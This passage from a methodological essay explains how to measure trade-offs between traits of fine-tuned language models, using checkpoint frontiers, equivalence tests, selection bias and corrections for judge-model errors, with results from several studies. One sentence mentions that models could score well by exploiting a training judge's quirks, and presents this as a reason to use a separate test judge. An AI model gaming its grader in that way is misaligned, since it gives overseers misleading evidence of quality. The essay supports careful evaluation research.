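Most of the evidence so far compares a model before and after a training run, which can reveal a loss but gives only two points. Suppose the developer of the five fictional chatbots had trained only D, the warmest, and compared it with the original, A. A straight line between them passes through C's exact scores, a warmth of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.80. A developer who relied on that line would underestimate the accuracy possible at that warmth, because B is just as warm as C and 6 points more accurate.

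Two points also can't show whether another recipe would have reached D's warmth with a smaller loss. To find out, a developer has to train many versions from one starting model.

### A procedure

1. Fix the starting model, and test it with the same prompts and chat format as every later version.
2. Before training, choose the traits, the tests, the scoring rules and the smallest loss that would matter.
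3. Vary the settings that control the trade-off, such as the weights on two rewards, the KL penalty or the amount of data. Save several checkpoints (copies of the model) during each run.
4. Repeat each setting with several random seeds, which change chance details such as the order of the examples.
5. Plot every checkpoint with its uncertainty, include the starting model, and mark the dominated points.
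6. Test the versions that seem to be on the frontier again, on questions that played no part in choosing them.

Plotting every point matters because one checkpoint can misrepresent a method. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics with and without SafeLoRA, which adjusts the trained weights to preserve safety.

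| Version | Mathematics accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.94% | 5.11% |
| Ordinary training | 68.46% | 6.93% |
| SafeLoRA, safest checkpoint | 49.73% | 2.50% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate checkpoint | 67.78% | 3.18% |

SafeLoRA's most accurate checkpoint loses less than a point of the gain in mathematics and still cuts harmful answers by more than half. Its safest checkpoint loses most of that gain, so judging the method by that checkpoint alone would overstate the tradeoff.

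A thorough sweep takes a lot of computation. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) used DPO to train four open models to carry out tasks with simulated tools, such as updating a patient's prescription. It trained them for safety, for helpfulness, for one and then the other in both orders, and for both at once. With two values of β, three seeds and a few other variations, that came to 480 runs and about 400 days of computation on a single GPU. Checkpoints and averaged weights take much less computation because they provide more points without more training runs.

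The order of training mattered. About 84 percent of the safety gain remained after later helpfulness training, but later safety training removed nearly all of the helpfulness gain. A sweep using only one order would not have shown this difference.

Across all of Plaut's configurations, changes in safety and helpfulness fell close to a downward line (R² = 0.77), and training for both at once gave another point near that line. But a frontier is the outer edge of the points, which a line fitted through all of them doesn't measure. GPT-5.1, which supplied some of the training examples, scored 2.60 out of 3 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety, compared with 2.25 and 1.39 for Llama 3.1 8B before this training. A small model may not be able to match GPT-5.1, but the line describes what DPO achieved with this data and doesn't establish a limit.

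### Separate frontiers for SFT and DPO

In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) drew a frontier from checkpoints. They trained Qwen3-4B to give less weight to power, one of ten values in a standard psychological theory, and saved six checkpoints from SFT and six from DPO. Gain measures progress toward the target, and nVAT, explained below, measures how much the ten values shifted together. Chen and Shen prefer a lower nVAT. Bold marks each method's frontier.

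| Checkpoint | SFT gain | SFT nVAT | DPO gain | DPO nVAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −0.081 | 0.124 | **−0.005** | **0.122** |
| 120 | **0.029** | **0.112** | **0.120** | **0.126** |
| 160 | 0.012 | 0.121 | 0.103 | 0.141 |
| 240 | −0.028 | 0.124 | **0.125** | **0.131** |
| 280 | **−0.013** | **0.099** | 0.105 | 0.134 |
| 348 | −0.008 | 0.128 | 0.109 | 0.158 |

For both methods, the last checkpoint is dominated by an earlier one, so a developer who kept only the final models would have no point on either frontier. DPO gained far more than SFT in these results, although the paper's text reports the higher gain for SFT.

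An average can hide the kind of change that nVAT measures. Imagine that training lowers a model's approval of power in five scenes and leaves it alone in five others. Approval of tradition rises by one step in the first five scenes and falls by one step in the rest. The average change for tradition is zero, yet the two values moved in lockstep. Chen and Shen calculate the rank correlation between the shifts in every pair of values, collect the correlations in a table R, and define

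$$\text{nVAT} = \frac{\lVert R\rVert_F}{\sqrt{10}},$$

where the numerator is the square root of the sum of the squared correlations.

Every value correlates perfectly with itself, so this formula can't give a result below 1. The published figures are near 0.1, presumably because the calculation leaves out those self-correlations. In that case, an nVAT of 0.12 means a typical correlation of only about 0.04. The measure also treats welcome and unwelcome shifts alike, so a high nVAT suggests side effects but doesn't show that any trait got worse.

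The plot should include the starting model. Two of the five frontier points have a negative gain, meaning the model moved slightly away from the target. The starting model has zero gain and no shifts, so it would beat both points if we counted its nVAT as zero.

The gaps are also small. DPO's checkpoints at 120 and 240 differ by 0.005 on both measures, while nVAT had a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.02 in Chen and Shen's prompting experiments. Nobody can tell which checkpoint is better without repeated training runs.

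### When a skill counts as preserved

A finding of "no significant difference" doesn't show that a skill survived training, though researchers often report it that way. Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions before and after training, and 12 answers go from right to wrong while 8 go from wrong to right. Its score has dropped by 4 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval from about −11 to +3. The drop isn't significant because the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes a loss of 11 points, so the test was too small to show whether the skill survived.

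Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the claim that nothing changed. The researcher chooses a margin in advance, such as 5 points, and calls the versions equivalent only if the whole 90 percent interval lies between −5 and +5. (The usual name is TOST, for two one-sided tests, because the method rejects a large loss and a large gain separately.)

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives the number of questions this takes. If d is the share of questions that exactly one of the two versions gets right, and m is the margin, the number is about

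$$n = \left(\frac{2.49\,\sqrt{d}}{m}\right)^2.$$

In the example, d is 0.20, so a margin of 5 points needs about 500 questions and a margin of 2 points needs about 3,100. These sample sizes give an 80 percent chance of passing if the versions are equally good, and any true difference raises the number of questions needed.

Singh audited 16 published claims that compression left a model essentially unchanged, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance. In a larger collection of public results, accuracy was identical before and after compression in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the compressed model got a different set of questions right.

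*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) applied equivalence testing to post-training. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B with a form of DPO on questions about company filings, using eight seeds. Three tests of 160 questions each covered extraction (copying a company's ticker, the section and the date from a passage), tool calls (writing a correct command for a program) and routing (assigning a query one of five labels). The baseline scores come from the model after SFT, so the changes are due to the DPO stage.

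| Task | Before | After | Change | 90% interval | Verdict at ±5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 | −1.80 to +0.86 | Equivalent |
| Tool calls | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 | −5.31 to −1.95 | Inconclusive |
| Routing | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 | −34.92 to −25.47 | Meaningfully worse |

The verdicts use the three labels from *Steering Under Compression* (2026), which are more informative than pass or fail. Tool calls almost certainly got worse, because the interval excludes zero, but the loss may or may not exceed 5 points.

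The routing loss ranged from 17 to 45 points across seeds, so a single run could have made the problem look either moderate or severe.

The eight seeds reuse the same 160 questions, though, so the 1,280 results aren't independent. Of the 45 new errors on tool calls, 28 came from five questions. Yuan therefore calculated the intervals above by resampling whole questions, and checked the variation between seeds separately.

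The equivalence margin needs a justification too. *MoE-Sieve* (2026) reports a difference of 0.30 points that passed an equivalence test at a margin of ±3 points but failed at ±2, because results varied so much between seeds. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares English and Korean puzzles, used a margin of 10 points, so statistically detectable differences of up to 4.8 points in four models still counted as equivalent. With that margin, accuracy before and after warmth training could also count as equivalent, despite an average loss of 7.43 points.

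In Yuan's experiments, training steadily increased the model's preference for the better answer in each pair, but routing accuracy fell to 58.7 percent about halfway through and then recovered to 63.6 percent. In six of the eight runs, stopping halfway would have produced a model with both a weaker preference and lower routing accuracy than the final one.

### A collapse that the scorer created

At that halfway checkpoint, extraction also seemed to have collapsed, but mostly because the answer format had changed. The model had started to write "1" where the reference answer was "Item 1". Average accuracy was 61.6 percent under strict matching and 98.8 percent when Yuan's scorer treated the two as the same.

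Yuan wrote the lenient rule after seeing this problem in a pilot run and finalized it before the main experiment. Whether the rule is right depends on how the output is used. A person reading the output loses nothing, but a program that searches for the exact text "Item 1" would fail, so the strict score is more relevant there, although it measures formatting more than extraction.

The scoring method can affect a model's measured performance more than training does. Singh changed only the rule for finding the final answer in a model's text, and the model's score on school mathematics rose from 23.2 to 56.6 percent on the same outputs. Anyone plotting a frontier should read a sample of the answers behind any sudden drop to check whether the scoring rule caused it.

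### Lucky points

Noise makes an observed frontier look better than the real one. Suppose ten versions of a chatbot are identical, with a true accuracy of 80 percent and a true warmth of 60 percent. With 400 questions, the standard error of accuracy is 2 points. If warmth has the same standard error and all the errors are independent, the highest of the ten accuracy scores will average about 83 percent.

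There will also seem to be a trade-off. Rank the versions from most to least accurate. The third, for example, is on the frontier only if it is the warmest of the top three, which has a probability of 1/3. The expected number of versions on the frontier is therefore

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{10} \approx 2.9.$$

Accuracy falls as warmth rises along any frontier, so these three or so versions will appear to trade one for the other even though there is no real difference between them. If the developer tests them again on 400 new questions, their expected scores are still 80 and 60, so there is no reason to expect the same pattern.

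Real evaluations show a similar bias. In an experiment in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), choosing the best candidate and reporting its score on the same data inflated the score by 1.5 points with 3 candidates and by 4.0 points with 50. Scoring the chosen candidate on separate questions kept the bias within 0.4 points. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues estimated in *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) that the top scores on 14 benchmarks were 0.09 to 3.86 points too high. A comparison therefore unfairly favors a method tried in 50 versions over one tried in 3, unless both are scored on new questions.

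A developer who keeps only changes that appear to help can be misled even when testing a single change. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average overstatement. If a repair really lowers a score by 2 points and the measurement error is also 2 points, the measurements in which the repair appears to help overstate its effect by about 3 points on average.

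Some versions on the first frontier will probably be dominated on a fresh test. Dropping them without comment would hide the risk that a developer had already chosen one. In *Mind the Gap*, Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) recommend reporting two frontiers for the chosen versions, an optimistic one that leaves out those that are now dominated and a pessimistic one that counts them against the method. They tuned a conventional machine-learning model for two kinds of accuracy. Trying 500 settings instead of 200 raised the hypervolume from 0.643 to 0.656 on the tuning data but lowered the pessimistic hypervolume on new data from 0.606 to 0.572, which suggests that the longer search's gain was partly luck.

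### Tests and judges that miss the damage

Even a carefully measured frontier is of little use if the test can't detect the loss. If Ibrahim and colleagues had tested their warm Llama 8B only on plain questions, the warmth would have appeared harmless, because the large losses occurred only when users were sad or suggested a wrong answer. A sweep for warmth should include plain questions as well as questions with these cues, and plot the results separately, because an average would hide the difference.

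General ability tests are a poor substitute for testing the trait itself. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless data in several languages could change how often models complied with harmful requests, even when their MMLU scores stayed stable. Two tests of the same trait can also give conflicting results. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama 8B on mathematics, it was safer than the original model on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another.

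Judge models add their own errors. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, and it began to answer harmful requests with single letters. Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, marked many of these answers unsafe. The measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0 to 48.7 percent, although a single letter such as "C" can't help anyone cause harm. The researchers recommend always checking whether the answers are coherent.

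Errors that differ between versions can even reverse a result. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes the share of answers that a judge marks correct as

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0),$$

where θ is the true accuracy, q₁ is the share of right answers the judge accepts, and q₀ is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Say that an original model is 70 percent accurate and a warm version 66 percent. The judge accepts 95 percent of right answers from both, but it accepts 20 percent of the original's wrong answers and 40 percent of the warm version's, because they sound kind. The original then scores 72.5 percent and the warm version 76.3 percent, so a 4-point loss looks like a gain of nearly 4 points.

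The developer can correct for the judge's errors by having people label a sample of answers, estimating the judge's error rates from those labels, and solving the equation for θ. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to do this with confidence intervals. The sample has to include answers from each version because the judge's error rates can differ between them. If the developer applied the judge's error rates on the original's answers to the warm version, the warm version's corrected accuracy would be 75 percent, an apparent gain of 5 points, which is worse than no correction. Fiedler found such a reversal in real data on biology questions, where the judge was much better at grading one model than the other.

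If a judge's scores were used in training, a different judge should score the test. Plaut trained models on one judge's scores and tested them with another judge, so they couldn't do well just by learning the first judge's quirks.

### More than two traits

If ten versions have scores that are unrelated to each other, the expected number on the frontier grows quickly with the number of traits:

| Traits measured | Versions on the frontier, out of 10 |
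|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 8.1 |

The frontier is larger when traits conflict than when they rise and fall together, but in either case, being on a five-trait frontier is a weak reason to choose a model. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) cautions on theoretical grounds that a model that looks undominated on a sample may be close to the true frontier on only some of its objectives.

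Plotting traits two at a time can hide the best version of a chatbot. Suppose one version scores 0.6 on warmth, accuracy and calibration. Three others each score 0.7 on a different pair of these traits and 0.2 on the remaining one. In every two-way plot, one of the lopsided versions beats the balanced one on both axes. But none of them beats it on all three traits, and the balanced version is the only one without a serious weakness.

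Minimum thresholds are more practical here. A developer can remove the versions that fall below any threshold, then plot the rest on the two traits still in dispute and show the full table of scores beside the plot.

### What to publish

A developer who wants others to be able to check a claim about a trade-off should publish:

- the starting model's scores and every training setting tried
- the tests, scoring rules and equivalence margins, with the date of choosing them
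- every trait's score for every checkpoint and seed, including the dominated ones
- confidence intervals, and how many questions changed in each direction
- results on fresh questions for the versions on the frontier
- the judge's error rates for each version
- the individual answers, so that others can score them again

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports safety and over-refusal scores with and without the app's instructions. These give two points for a single trained model, which show the trade-off caused by the instructions. Measuring the trade-off caused by training would require the same scores for earlier checkpoints. Most such reports give no calibration figures.

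Yuan's release covers much more of the list. It includes the training pairs, the test questions, the scorer and all 40 saved checkpoints, and the paper gives the scores for each seed. Someone who disagrees about "Item 1" can rescore the extraction task with a stricter rule.
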